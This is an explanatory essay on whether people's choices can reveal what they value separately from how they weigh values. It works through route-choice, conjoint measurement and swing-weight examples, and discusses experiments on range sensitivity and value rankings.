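# Can choices show what people value separately from how they trade values off?

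## The question, and three reasons why choices may not answer it

A preference ranks one option above another, such as one job, flat or route to work. Several values usually lie behind it. Someone comparing two jobs may care about pay, free time and usefulness to others, and has to judge how well each job serves each value and how much each value counts. Outsiders see only which job the person chooses. Economists have treated choices as evidence of what people want since Paul Samuelson developed the theory of revealed preference in 1938. Market researchers and transport planners do the same, and AI companies train chatbots on records of which of two answers a person liked better. There is an old question about how much of the judgement behind a choice can be inferred from the choice itself, and part of the answer is mathematical.

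The judgement has two parts. *Value content*, which some computer scientists call grounding, is a function that scores each option in some domain for how well it serves a value. *Weights* are the numbers a person uses to combine the scores into one overall ranking. (The general word for the combining rule is aggregation, and the rule may be more complicated than a weighted sum.) A *pairwise choice* is a record that a person picked one of two options. Two people can turn down the better-paid job for different reasons. One thinks the extra money would hardly improve life, which is a matter of value content. The other expects it to improve life a good deal but gives more weight to friends and family.

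### One driver, two routes

A small example comes from Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A driver can take a short trip through a congested city centre, or a slightly slower trip by highway that burns much less fuel. Two values matter, efficiency and sustainability. The efficiency score is travel time with a minus sign, and the sustainability score is a cost for the fuel, also negative. The city route scores (−1.8, −2.0) and the highway (−2.1, −1.2). The driver holds efficiency twice as important as sustainability, so the weights are 2 and 1:

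- City: 2 × (−1.8) + 1 × (−2.0) = −5.6
- Highway: 2 × (−2.1) + 1 × (−1.2) = −5.4

The driver cares more about speed than fuel but still chooses the highway, the slower road, because the large saving in fuel outweighs the small loss of time. So the chosen option may not be the best one on the most important value, and we can't infer the order of importance directly from the choice.

The choice is still informative to an observer who already knows the scores. The highway comes out ahead exactly when 0.8 times the weight on sustainability exceeds 0.3 times the weight on efficiency, so efficiency must count less than 8/3 (about 2.7) times as much as sustainability. That rules out a driver with weights of 3 on efficiency and 1 on sustainability, but leaves every ratio below 8/3 open. Choices between other pairs of routes would add upper and lower limits, and enough well-chosen pairs would narrow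 the range around 2. Choices can therefore give the weights if the observer already knows the content, but a problem arises when the observer has to learn the content from the same choices.

### When more data would not help

Economists first met this problem in markets. A sales record gives a price and a quantity, and both depend on supply and demand. In 1915, Philip Wright pointed out that an apparent upward-sloping demand curve for pig iron was really a supply curve traced out by shifts in demand (Lewbel 2018, *The Identification Zoo*). A longer series of the same prices and quantities would have given a more precise estimate of that curve, but it would still not have been the demand curve.

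The economist Tjalling Koopmans (1949), in *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction*, located the difficulty by dividing inference into two steps. The first goes from the observations to the probability distribution behind them, and the second goes from that distribution to the quantities in the theory, such as the slope of a demand curve. More data help only with the first step. Koopmans called the second step the identification problem. Lewbel's test is whether someone who knew the whole population from which the data come would then know the parameter. If not, no estimator will converge on its true value, however large the sample.

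Chiappori and Ekeland (2005), in *The Micro Economics of Group Behavior*, distinguish identifiability from identification. A model is *identifiable* if perfect knowledge of behaviour would leave only one possible underlying structure. They use "identification" for the whole practical task, with finitely many observations, measurement error and differences between people. (Lewbel calls their "identifiability" point identification, and usage varies a good deal.) Two models that predict exactly the same choices are *observationally equivalent*. A model is not identifiable if such pairs exist, and many such pairs exist for content and weights.

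### The rescaling ambiguity

If we double every sustainability score in the example, the city route has (−1.8, −4.0) and the highway has (−2.1, −2.4). If we also halve the weight on sustainability, from 1 to 0.5, the totals are still −5.6 and −5.4, and the total for any other route would also stay the same. But efficiency, which was twice as important as sustainability, is now four times as important.

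Nothing about the driver has changed. If the first set of scores counts fuel in litres, the second counts it in half-litres, and each half-litre matters half as much. "Twice as important" therefore has no definite meaning until someone fixes the units of both values. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues warn that the result of combining values depends on the units. For example, if we halve the original sustainability scores but leave the weights at 2 and 1, the totals become −4.6 for the city and −4.8 for the highway, and the driver switches routes only because we didn't adjust the weight for the new unit. Their paper also proves which changes to the content are harmless when the weights stay the same. One may multiply all the values by the same positive factor and add a constant to each, since a constant changes every route's total by the same amount. These harmless changes do not include multiplying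 each value by a separate factor.

The usual response to this kind of ambiguity is a *normalisation*, a convention that picks one model out of an equivalent set without adding evidence. A popular one makes the weights sum to one, so that (2, 1) becomes (2/3, 1/3). This removes a factor common to all the weights, but not the rescaling ambiguity. With half-litres as the unit, the driver's weights are (2, 0.5), which become (0.8, 0.2) and also sum to one. Two analysts could therefore report that sustainability makes up a third and a fifth of what the driver cares about, respectively, and both reports would fit every choice the driver will ever make.

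Whether a normalisation does any harm depends on what one wants to know. Lewbel calls a normalisation free if the quantities of interest are the same under every convention. His example of one that is not free comes from surveys of willingness to pay. The model's scale has to be in dollars there because the survey is meant to produce a dollar amount, and the price in the question supplies that unit. Someone who only wants to predict the driver's route can choose any unit for sustainability. But if they want to report how much the driver cares about sustainability, the answer depends on the unit, and there is no price to set it.

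### The mixing ambiguity

A change of units leaves the values recognisable, but other changes can replace one value with another. We can add the two original scores together and call the sum thrift, since it counts both the time and the fuel the trip uses, and keep efficiency as the other value. On thrift and efficiency, the city route scores (−3.8, −1.8) and the highway (−3.3, −2.1). If both values have a weight of 1, the totals are −5.6 and −5.4, the same as before. In this account, the driver cares equally about thrift and efficiency and has no separate concern for sustainability.

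In an absurd extreme case, one value is efficiency and the other is the old total, renamed something like "a good trip". A weight of 0 on efficiency and 1 on "a good trip" then reproduces every choice. The driver now has a single value and faces no trade-off, because the old weights are part of the definition of "a good trip".

| Values in the account | City | Highway | Weights | Totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
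| Efficiency, sustainability | (−1.8, −2.0) | (−2.1, −1.2) | 2, 1 | −5.6, −5.4 |
| Efficiency, sustainability in half-units | (−1.8, −4.0) | (−2.1, −2.4) | 2, 0.5 | −5.6, −5.4 |
| Thrift, efficiency | (−3.8, −1.8) | (−3.3, −2.1) | 1, 1 | −5.6, −5.4 |
| Efficiency, "a good trip" | (−1.8, −5.6) | (−2.1, −5.4) | 0, 1 | −5.6, −5.4 |

The general form takes one line of matrix algebra. Write v for the column of an option's scores on m values and w for the column of weights, so that the total is w·v. Take any invertible m × m matrix A, that is, any way of blending the values that one could undo again. Replace v by Av, and replace w by (A⁻¹)ᵀw, the inverse transpose of A applied to the old weights. The new total is

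((A⁻¹)ᵀw)·(Av) = wᵀA⁻¹Av = w·v.

The new weights undo the blending of the values for every option, so every choice stays the same. In the thrift and efficiency example, A has the rows (1, 1) and (1, 0), and the formula turns the weights (2, 1) into (1, 1). Rescaling is the special case in which A has positive numbers on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

For a single person, the freedom is greater still. Any score, such as the number of petrol stations on the way, can be the first value with a weight of 1, and the second value is then whatever is left of the total. Choices by several people with different weights narrow the possibilities if the people share the same content, because the same few scores must then account for everybody's totals, but they still don't leave only one answer. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*,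 met the same problem when they modelled each chatbot user's preferences as a weighted sum of shared base functions. Any invertible matrix and its inverse can be inserted between the weights and the base functions without changing the totals. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, explain that the data fix each user's total and the range of totals the base functions can produce together, but not any single base function. One could therefore make a base function resemble a named concept as much or as little as one liked without changing any prediction.

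Restrictions help only in part. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues do not allow negative weights, which rules out blends that would need them but still allows thrift and efficiency. *Recommendations with Sparse Comparison Data* (2025), a paper on recommender systems, adds a penalty that keeps the users' numbers and the items' numbers balanced in size. This rules out stretching but not rotation, so the values can still be rotated into one another.

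### From rankings to frequencies

So far the driver has made no mistakes, and error-free pairwise choices, even between all possible routes, give an observer only a ranking. The totals −5.6 and −5.4 could be replaced with 1 and 2, or with 1 and 1,000, because any new numbers in the same order would predict the same choices. Economists therefore call utility, their word for an option's overall worth to a person, ordinal rather than cardinal.

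Real people waver, and the wavering is useful. The *Bradley–Terry model*, also known as the logit model, makes the probability of a choice depend on the gap between the two utilities:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u(A) − u(B))).

Equal utilities give a probability of one half, and a wide gap gives near certainty. The driver's gap of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of taking the highway. An observer who knows that the driver takes the highway 55% of the time can also recover the gap, which no single choice could show, by taking the logarithm of 0.55/0.45. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey of how developers train language models on human comparisons, points out that only such differences are identifiable. Adding ten to the utility of every option leaves every frequency unchanged.

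This means the scale of the weights is no longer an arbitrary convention. Scaling them down from (2, 1) to (2/3, 1/3) leaves the driver's ranking the same, but it shrinks the gap to 0.067 and lowers the predicted share of highway trips to just under 52%. The formula assumes a fixed amount of randomness, so the utilities have to be in units that match. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) includes a proof that comparisons alone don't determine the scale if the randomness can also vary.

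The difference between identifiability and estimation is also easiest to see with frequencies. With a hundred trips, the standard error on the share of highway trips is about five percentage points, so a driver who takes the highway 55% of the time is hard to tell from one who tosses a coin. With ten thousand trips, the standard error falls to half a point. More trips solve this estimation problem but not the identifiability problem, because all four accounts in the table have a gap of 0.2 and predict 55%. Even a million trips, which would measure the gap very precisely, would not favour one account over another.

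### Budgets and trade-off rates

Choices mostly identify the rate at which a person swaps one good thing for another, rather than content and weights, and they reveal this rate only where the person cannot have both. Suppose a new tunnel offered a trip both faster and cheaper than either route. Any driver who cared at all about both values would take it, whatever the weights, so the observer would learn almost nothing. Scarcity removes such options, as a budget does for a shopper. OpenStax's *Key Concepts and Summary* describes the budget constraint as the edge of what a person can afford, with a slope that depends on relative prices. Along that edge, more of one good always means less of another.

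In a worked example from CORE Econ's *Unit 3 Doing the best you can*, a man called Karim finds these combinations of free time and spending equally good: 15 hours with €540, 16 with €446, 17 with €376, 18 with €323, 19 with €282 and 20 with €250. The amount of spending he would give up for one more hour is his *trade-off rate*, which economists call the marginal rate of substitution. It falls from €94 for the sixteenth hour to €32 for the twentieth. If an hour of free time costs him €60 in lost pay, his best affordable combination is one where his trade-off rate is also €60, which among these combinations happens near 17 hours. An observer who knows his wage and sees him choose about 17 hours can therefore infer that his rate at that point is €60.

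The rate is a quotient of products:

(weight on free time × points per extra hour) / (weight on spending × points per extra euro).

The choice fixes the quotient at 60, but not the weights and points that produce it. Both weights could be 1, with an hour adding sixty times as many points as a euro. Or free time could have three times the weight of spending, with an hour adding only twenty times as many points as a euro. The driver's choices also identify only a rate. In every row of the table, one point of the original efficiency score makes up for two points of the original sustainability score.

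Karim's numbers also show the third ambiguity, which is about curvature. His rate falls as his free time grows. The reason may lie in the content of his values, if the twentieth hour off does less for him than the sixteenth. Or it may lie in the aggregation, if every hour does him as much good as the last but he combines his values in a way that gives more weight to whichever is running short. The two explanations can produce identical curves, and when they do, no choice between bundles of time and money can distinguish them.

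Even inferring the trade-off rate from choices requires assumptions. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, notes that choices reveal payoffs only relative to assumptions about the options people had, what they knew about them and how much randomness entered the choice. For example, a driver who takes the city route because they don't know about the highway isn't making a trade-off between the two.

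### Why the split matters

If two accounts predict the same choices, asking which is true may seem pointless, and it is pointless for a navigation app that only has to suggest tomorrow's route.

The question matters in practice when people disagree. If two drivers share a car and agree on what sustainability is but weigh it differently, a compromise between their priorities may satisfy both. If they mean different things by the word, averaging their weights combines numbers in different units. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues mention fairness, which some people take to be balanced give and take and others an equal share of the work, so two coworkers could both put fairness first and still disagree about every rota.

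There is evidence that such cases are common. *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation* (Hanel, Maio and colleagues, 2018) reviews earlier surveys in which a person's country explained only 2 to 12% of the variation in how important people said various values were. Turkish respondents valued equality as highly as other Europeans did but supported gender equality less, and in Turkey the two attitudes were slightly negatively correlated. The researchers then asked 630 people in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom, most of them students, for typical situations in which a value mattered, and found several differences between the countries in what came to mind. In a follow-up with 677 people, however, participants could match examples to the right value even when only people in another country had thought of them. So the groups differ more in which examples come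 to mind than in what they would accept as an example. *Social Construction of the Value–Behavior Relation* (Ponizovskiy, Grigoryan and colleagues, 2019) argues that a value bears on an action only if the person sees the action as an instance of that value, so this difference can be enough to change behaviour.

People who mean different things by a word like "good" can still really disagree. Plunkett and Sundell (2013) argue in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms* that their disagreement can be about how to use the word. Rast, in *Value Disagreement and Two Aspects of Meaning*, accepts that value disputes can concern the meaning of evaluative words, though he denies that the parties negotiate it. On both views the parties have something to argue about, but a dispute over meaning is different from a dispute over priorities.

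Work on AI has mostly overlooked the distinction between what people value and how they trade values off. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, a review of 94 papers on aligning AI with human values, reports that most of them never define values and use preferences in their place. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) criticizes utility functions and preference orderings as poor at distinguishing values from other signals. The algebra above confirms this criticism in one important case, because swapping content and weights leaves the preference ordering unchanged.

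Predictions also become less reliable when circumstances change. Two drivers, Ann and Ben, might both prefer the city route. Ann uses the original scores with weights of 2 and 0.5, because sustainability does not matter much to her. Ben uses weights of 2 and 1, but he halves the sustainability scores because he believes that a scheme run by his petrol company makes up for half the harm his fuel does. Both arrive at −4.6 for the city and −4.8 for the highway, and until something changes they will choose every route with the same frequency. Then a newspaper reports that the scheme is a sham. Ben goes back to the full scores, which changes his totals to −5.6 and −5.4, so he now prefers the highway, while Ann still prefers the city. A model that fitted both drivers' past choices perfectly could have predicted either response for either of them.

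## Asking people how important each value is

The mixing ambiguity arose because we could define the values however we liked, for example by blending time and fuel into "thrift". Suppose instead that each value depends on a single measurable attribute, with efficiency depending only on travel time and sustainability only on fuel. This is an *exclusion restriction*, an assumption that a variable affects only one part of a model. If the person has also compared every combination of time and fuel with every other, their choices reveal far more than the driver's did. Decision analysts, who help people and organisations with problems such as where to build a power plant, have based practical methods on this result.

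### The additive theorem

The economist Gérard Debreu (1959), in *Topological Methods in Cardinal Utility Theory*, found the result first. The psychologist R. Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey found it independently in 1964, and their name for it, conjoint measurement, has stuck. It concerns the additive model, in which a person prefers option x to option y exactly when

v₁(x₁) + v₂(x₂) + … + vₙ(xₙ) > v₁(y₁) + v₂(y₂) + … + vₙ(yₙ).

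Here x₁ is the level of the first attribute in option x, such as a travel time of 20 minutes, and v₁ is a function of that attribute only. When do a person's choices fit such a model? Bouyssou and Pirlot, in *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM*, give these conditions for a person who ranks all possible combinations of levels:

- The ranking is complete and transitive.
- The attributes are independent. If two options have the same level on some attributes, it makes no difference to the preference between them what that level is.
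- If one level of an attribute makes an option better than a rival and another level makes it worse, some level in between makes the two exactly equal (restricted solvability).
- No difference is so large that enough small steps of equal worth could not cover it (the Archimedean condition).
- At least three attributes matter to the person.

With only two attributes, both must matter and the ranking must also pass a test called the Thomsen condition. If (x₁, x₂) is exactly as good as (y₁, y₂), and (y₁, z₂) is exactly as good as (z₁, x₂), then (x₁, z₂) must be exactly as good as (z₁, y₂). It is easy to see why an additive model needs this. Write each of the first two ties as an equation between sums, add the equations, and cancel what appears on both sides. The third tie is what remains. (Debreu worked with continuous preferences rather than solvability. Wakker (1988), in *The Algebraic versus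 the Topological Approach to Additive Representations*, argues that the algebraic conditions are preferable.)

Under these conditions, the choices leave very little freedom. If a second set of functions v′ fits them all as well, then for every attribute i

vᵢ = α vᵢ′ + βᵢ,

where α is a positive number common to all the attributes and each attribute has its own constant βᵢ. One may change the unit of all the functions together and shift each of them up or down, and nothing else. So the choices determine the shape of each function and every trade-off rate between attributes, and the mixing ambiguity is gone.

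The result depends heavily on the exclusion restriction, which the analyst supplies. If sustainability covers noise as well as fuel, we get one function for fuel and one for noise, and we cannot tell from the choices whether these are two values or two parts of one. The theorem is about attributes, which an observer can measure, and people's values may not correspond to them one to one.

Independence is also a restrictive assumption. Bouyssou and Pirlot give the example of a diner who prefers red wine with beef and white wine with fish, so the preference between wines depends on the main course. They also mention someone who likes pizza better than steak but would rather have pizza today and steak tomorrow than pizza on both days. Many analysts reply that such cases come from a poor choice of attributes, and that "variety" should have been on the list. Changing the attributes often works,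 but the analyst is then choosing them partly to make the additive model fit.

### A chain of equal trade-offs

A consultant's search for an office, an example that Bouyssou and Pirlot borrow from the decision analysis literature, shows how choices can reveal the shape of a function. Two of the attributes are the commute in minutes and the percentage of current clients who live nearby. One office has a commute of 20 minutes and 70% of clients nearby. When asked how much that percentage would have to rise to make up for a commute of 25 minutes, the consultant answers 8 percentage points, so (20 minutes, 70%) is exactly as good as (25 minutes, 78%).

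Now we ask the same question starting from 78%. This time the answer is 10 points, so (20 minutes, 78%) is exactly as good as (25 minutes, 88%). The steps from 70% to 78% and from 78% to 88% each make up for the same five extra minutes, so they must be worth the same. If we set v(70%) = 0 and v(78%) = 1, then v(88%) = 2. The consultant has diminishing returns to nearby clients, since the second step takes 10 points to add as much value as the first adds with 8.

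The five minutes serve only as a fixed unit of measurement, so we didn't need to know what they are worth, or whether the consultant minds the twenty-fifth minute more than the tenth. Further questions extend the chain, which analysts call a standard sequence. A step in clients can then serve as the unit for measuring the commute, and smaller steps fill in the gaps. If the conditions of the theorem hold, this process gives both functions in full.

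At no point did anyone ask the consultant whether clients are more important than the commute, and the finished model contains no separate number for it. If an analyst wants a weight, they have to choose a range and stretch the function so that it runs from 0 to 1 over that range. Between 70% and 88%, the function rises by 2 units, so the analyst divides the scores by 2 and gives clients a weight of 2. Between 70% and 78%, it rises by only 1 unit, so the weight is 1. In general,

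wᵢ = vᵢ(best level) − vᵢ(worst level).

The consultant's preferences are the same in both cases. The theorem doesn't remove the rescaling ambiguity, because each v is already a weight multiplied by a score, and choosing a range is just a way of splitting that product.

The ambiguity about curvature also remains, though less obviously. Someone who multiplies hours of free time by euros of spending and picks the option with the larger product makes the same choices as someone who adds log hours to log euros, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. In the first description, each hour counts the same, and the trade-off rate falls because the two goods are multiplied. In the second, the goods are added, and the rate falls because each has diminishing returns. Bouyssou and Pirlot point out that any additive model can be turned into a multiplicative one in this way. The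 theorem therefore fixes the curves only if we assume that the values are added.

With a limited number of options, choices may not fully determine even the curves. In an example from Bouyssou and Pirlot, one attribute has three levels and another has two. A complete ranking of the six combinations allows the value of the middle level to lie either a third or two thirds of the way from the worst level to the best. Exact ties help most, because each tie gives an equation, while a preference gives only an inequality. *Unique Finite Conjoint Measurement* connects uniqueness in the finite case to having enough ties with linearly independent equations.

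Long chains of ties are hard to collect, though. The questions are about imaginary options, people find it harder to say when two things are equally good than which is better, and an error in the first step carries over into all the later ones. Bouyssou and Pirlot report that analysts seldom use standard sequences in practice. Most use shorter methods that ask for scores and weights separately, so people again have to interpret the word "important".

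### Why a weight has to grow with the range

In *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees*, Pöyhönen (1998) imagines a job seeker whose most important goal is a high salary. Even so, this person would turn down a job that paid 10 Finnish marks more if it was otherwise worse than the rest, because the salary difference is tiny. Decision analysts therefore use an attribute's weight, called a *swing weight*, to represent the importance of changing that attribute from its worst level to its best. To find it, they ask people to imagine an option that is at its worst on every attribute, and then ask how much improving one attribute to its best level would be worth compared with doing the same for another.

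An attribute's swing weight has to grow with its range. Suppose the flats on a tenant's list cost between €800 and €1,000 a month and are between 20 and 40 minutes from work. The tenant would pay €5 a month for each minute off the commute, at any point in these ranges. The full €200 swing in rent is worth 40 minutes of commuting, and the full swing in the commute is 20 minutes, so the weights are 2 to 1, or 2/3 for rent and 1/3 for the commute.

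Then a flat at €1,200 comes onto the list. The range of rents doubles, its swing is now worth 80 minutes, and the weights should be 4 to 1, or 0.8 and 0.2. For weights that sum to one, Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978), in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives*, derive the general rule

new weight = Tw / (Tw + 1 − w),

where w is the old weight of the attribute whose range changed and T is the factor by which its swing has grown. With w = 2/3 and T = 2, this gives 0.8.

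The tenant might feel just as strongly about rent as before and so leave the weights unchanged. Flat A costs €800 and is 36 minutes away. Flat B costs €860 and is 28 minutes away, so it saves 8 minutes for €60, or €7.50 a minute. That is more than the tenant is willing to pay, so the tenant should prefer A.

| Range of rents | Weights (rent, commute) | Flat A | Flat B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
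| €800–1,000 | 2/3, 1/3 | 0.73 | 0.67 | A |
| €800–1,200 | 2/3, 1/3 (unchanged) | 0.73 | 0.77 | B |
| €800–1,200 | 0.8, 0.2 (adjusted) | 0.84 | 0.80 | A |

An expensive flat that the tenant would never rent has reversed the choice between two others, because applying the old weights to the new scale makes the tenant appear willing to pay €10 a minute, twice the true rate.

This is why decision analysts warn strongly against asking people which attribute matters more. Bouyssou and Pirlot call it a common but critical mistake, and say that the question makes no sense in an additive model. Keeney (2002), in *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs*, defines a value trade-off as the gain on one objective that makes up for a given loss on another. On this definition, "clean air is more important than cost" is not a trade-off, because it leaves out how much cleaner the air would be and how much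 more it would cost. The statement would be equally true, or equally meaningless, in a city that could remove half its smog for the price of a bus and in one that could barely reduce its smog with its entire budget.

### Do people adjust?

A simple solution would be to show people the ranges and trust them to take these into account. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt tested this with 24 psychology students, who compared five apartments in one task and five sites for a natural gas plant in another, with six attributes each. The students scored the options from 0 to 100 on each attribute, gave the least important attribute a weight of 10, and stated the other weights as multiples of it. The instructions told them to consider the ranges. They later repeated the tasks with a different range for one attribute. For example, the number of break-ins a year at the worst apartment changed from 20 to 15,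 or from 15 to 20.

Twenty students followed the instructions, which gave 40 revised weights. Of these, 19 moved in the right direction, about what one would expect from guessing, and only one was exactly right. The test was hard because the correct changes were mostly between 5 and 15%, and ordinary inconsistency from one attempt to the next could have hidden them. The students' errors changed which option came out best in only three of the 40 cases.

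So the researchers made the task almost trivial for another 69 students. Three cars differed in mileage (30, 20 and 10 miles per gallon) and in how heavy they were. The experimenter supplied the scores and said that mileage was twice as important as heaviness, given the available range. The students then had to suppose that an invention had doubled every car's mileage. Of the 34 who were asked whether the weights should change, 24 said no, and only five gave the correct weights of 0.8 for mileage and 0.2 for heaviness. The other 35 were told that the weights should change and were asked by how much, but only seven moved them in the right direction.

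The correct answer in that experiment assumes that each extra mile per gallon is worth the same, as the experimenter's scores implied. But a driver who thinks about fuel bills will care about gallons saved. Going from 10 to 30 miles per gallon saves 6.7 gallons every 100 miles, while going from 20 to 60 saves only 3.3, so the swing halves and the weight on mileage should go down. Most of the second group's wrong answers went in that direction. The researchers thought the wording had confused people, which may well be true, but nobody can say how a weight should change without knowing exactly what the person values. The students who saw no need for any change are harder to excuse, since the swing changes whichever way it is counted.

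*The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* (von Nitzsch and Weber, 1993) later measured the size of the adjustment, using two ways of obtaining weights. People adjusted too little with both, but the bias was smaller when the weights came from a regression than when people stated ratios directly. The paper also introduced a range sensitivity index, which is 1 if the weights change as much as they should and 0 if they don't change at all. According to *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009), von Nitzsch and Weber's index values ranged from 0.17 to 0.75, with a mean of 0.34.

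It matters a good deal how one asks. Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, ran two experiments on three methods. Monat gives the index values:

| Method | What people judge | Range sensitivity index |
|---|---|---|
| Direct rating | How important the attribute is | 0.12 |
| Swing weights | How much its worst-to-best change is worth | 0.62 |
| Trade-offs | How much of one attribute makes up for another | 0.63–0.78 |

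Fischer's explanation is that people take the range into account to the extent that the task makes them compare amounts across attributes. People have to make this comparison to answer a trade-off question, but not to rate importance. This fits the theory well, because a trade-off question is a small piece of a standard sequence.

An index of 0.62 can still lead to a bad decision. In Monat's example, a car buyer puts a weight of 0.7 on price and 0.1 each on mileage, performance and style. The three cars cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100, and each attribute is scored from 0 for the worst car to 10 for the best. The cheapest car gets 7 points for being $200 cheaper than the most expensive one and nothing for anything else. It still beats the most expensive car, which is the best on everything except price, by 7 to 3. Full adjustment would cut the weight on price to about 0.18 and reverse the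 result by a wide margin. With Monat's weights for an index of 0.62, price still has a weight of 0.51, and the cheapest car wins by 5.07 to 4.94. Monat chose the numbers to produce this problem, with a very heavy weight on an attribute that hardly varies. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt's three cases in 40 are probably closer to what happens in an ordinary problem.

### Trade-off questions have a bias of their own

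Trade-off questions may be the best of the three methods, but Fischer noticed that they gave more weight to the most important attribute than the other methods did. Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, suggest a possible reason.

In their study, rents ran from €600 to €1,500, commutes from 5 to 15 kilometres and distances to the shops from 100 to 500 metres. In a typical question, two flats both rent for €1,500 and are far from the shops, but one has the shortest commute and the other the longest. People say what rent would make the second flat as good as the first. If they say €1,100, and each euro is worth the same, then the shortest commute is worth €400 more than the longest. Rents span €900, so the commute has 0.44 times the weight of rent. But people tend to start at €1,500 and stop too early, a well-known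 effect called anchoring. Someone who stops at €1,200 gives the commute only a third of the weight of rent.

One can also have people adjust the most important attribute, by asking how much of an improvement in the commute would match the full swing in the least important attribute, here the distance to the shops. If people again stop too early, a small improvement in the commute seems to match the full shopping swing, and the commute gets too much weight instead of too little. So Sun and colleagues predicted that the two sets of questions would produce opposite errors, and tested this on 336 people in six European countries who answered both.

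The prediction held. The most important attribute, which was rent for 85% of the participants, had an average weight of 0.592 when people adjusted it and 0.553 when the least important attribute was the reference. The middle attribute's average weight rose from 0.272 to 0.331. For one participant, the middle attribute's weight differed by 0.66 between the two versions, which is most of the possible range. In theory, the two versions should give identical weights, because both measure the same preferences.

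Sun and colleagues recommend asking both sets of questions and finding the weights that best fit all the answers. The resulting averages for the most important and the middle attribute lie between the two extremes, as they must if two opposite errors partly cancel. Using both sets is a sensible precaution, but the results don't show that the combined weights are more accurate, because there is no known true weight to compare them with. The researchers also dropped 68 of their 440 recruits because their answers were outside the ranges or did not vary, so the questions are hard even for willing participants.

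Pöyhönen found a more general problem when comparing five weighting methods that should have given the same weights. The weights differed because people used only the numbers that each method seemed to suggest. On this account, the numbers show little more than the order of importance. Someone who gives one attribute 10 points and the next one 20 may mean only that the second is more important, not that it is twice as important. This would also explain why an attribute tends to get a larger total weight when the analyst splits it into parts, since each part gets a fairly large number of its own. In one of Pöyhönen's experiments, people who understood the method better showed less bias, but most of the participants in these experiments were students with nothing at stake.

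### Freedom against equality

The studies so far gave respondents ranges, even if respondents ignored them. Surveys about political and moral values usually give none. Respondents see names such as freedom and equality and say which is more important. They make a pairwise choice between values rather than between options that serve those values.

The most careful test of whether people can do this, *Measuring Value Choices* (Jacoby 2011), uses a representative sample of 1,000 adults from the 2006 Cooperative Congressional Election Study, an American internet survey. Respondents first read short definitions of five values: freedom, equality, economic security, morality and social order. Equality, for instance, meant that everyone has the same chance to get ahead. They then saw all ten possible sets of three values and picked the most and least important in each. Each pair of values, such as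 freedom and equality, appears in three of the sets, so the survey has three separate comparisons of every pair for each person.

Of the 812 people who completed the task, 83.5% gave the same answer all three times for at least five of the ten pairs. Someone answering at random would be that consistent on only two or three pairs on average. Nobody was consistent on all ten. Jacoby took each person's majority answer for each pair and checked whether these answers formed a ranking without cycles or ties. They did for 70% of respondents, but ten coin tosses would produce such a ranking only 12% of the time. In a similar survey in 2005, 88% of people gave answers that formed such a ranking, and 13% were consistent on every pair.

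After the election, 652 respondents also ranked the five values directly. The median correlation between a person's two orderings was 0.70. But for 80 people, or 12%, it was negative, and for six of them the second ranking was close to the reverse of the first. Jacoby attributes this mostly to measurement error, because people who gave contradictory rankings had changed their political views only slightly more than others. More recent evidence suggests that asking people to compare values is still better than asking about each one separately, because people tend to rate every popular value highly. In a survey experiment on the values of liberal democracy, *Scaled Paired Comparisons as an Alternative to Ratings and Rankings* (2025) found that paired comparisons took longer than ratings but were more reliable.

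So most people do have an ordering of some kind, and it is fairly stable over a few weeks. But if we read "freedom is more important than equality" as a statement about swings, it needs a range for each value, and the survey doesn't specify either one. One respondent may imagine losing all freedom versus losing all equality. Another may have in mind the changes that American politicians were actually proposing in 2006, and a third may be thinking of a speech. Each will give consistent and transitive answers as long as they keep the same picture in mind, so consistency shows that there is something to measure but not what it is.

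We also can't infer what these people would choose when the options offer different amounts of each value. A person who puts freedom first may accept a small restriction, such as compulsory schooling, if it gives many more children a fair chance in life. The driver in the first section took the highway for the same reason, despite caring more about speed.

The survey also left some of the content of the values open. It defined morality as living by the rules that most people agree make up decent behaviour, and respondents had to fill in those rules themselves, as the two coworkers did with fairness. This makes a ranking of named values harder to interpret than the weights on rent and commuting, because everyone agrees on what a kilometre is.

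### Importance as an attitude

The students who didn't change their weights may have been correctly answering a different question, as Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt suspected. In ordinary speech, a value's importance stays the same from one situation to another. "Money is always the most important consideration" can still be true after a more expensive flat is added to the list. In a 1984 study of pollution control, Stewart and Ely found that weights were only weakly sensitive to range. Monat quotes them as suggesting that such weights express "general values or attitudes toward the criteria, not specific tradeoffs among them."

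Monat's review has some support for this view. Beattie and Baron (1991) found no effect of the range on people's weights in five of six experiments. The exception used made-up scales of leadership and interpersonal skills, which participants could not relate to anything they knew, so they relied on the range in front of them to judge what counted as a large difference. Beattie and Baron concluded that people have "true weights" that do not depend on context, possibly with a moral basis. Goldstein (1990), however, had students judge apartments while the range of rents varied. The students adjusted their weights, and Goldstein concluded that people don't hold on to a general notion of importance.

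The political survey also gives reason to think that the attitude is real. In Jacoby's data, people who ranked morality higher were more conservative and more Republican, and the five-value ranking accounted for 36% of the variation in ideology and 35% of that in party identification. A meaningless ranking could not account for that much. But the link doesn't show that the ranking causes people's politics, since loyal Republicans may learn from their party which values to put first. It also doesn't show the rate at which people would trade one value for another.

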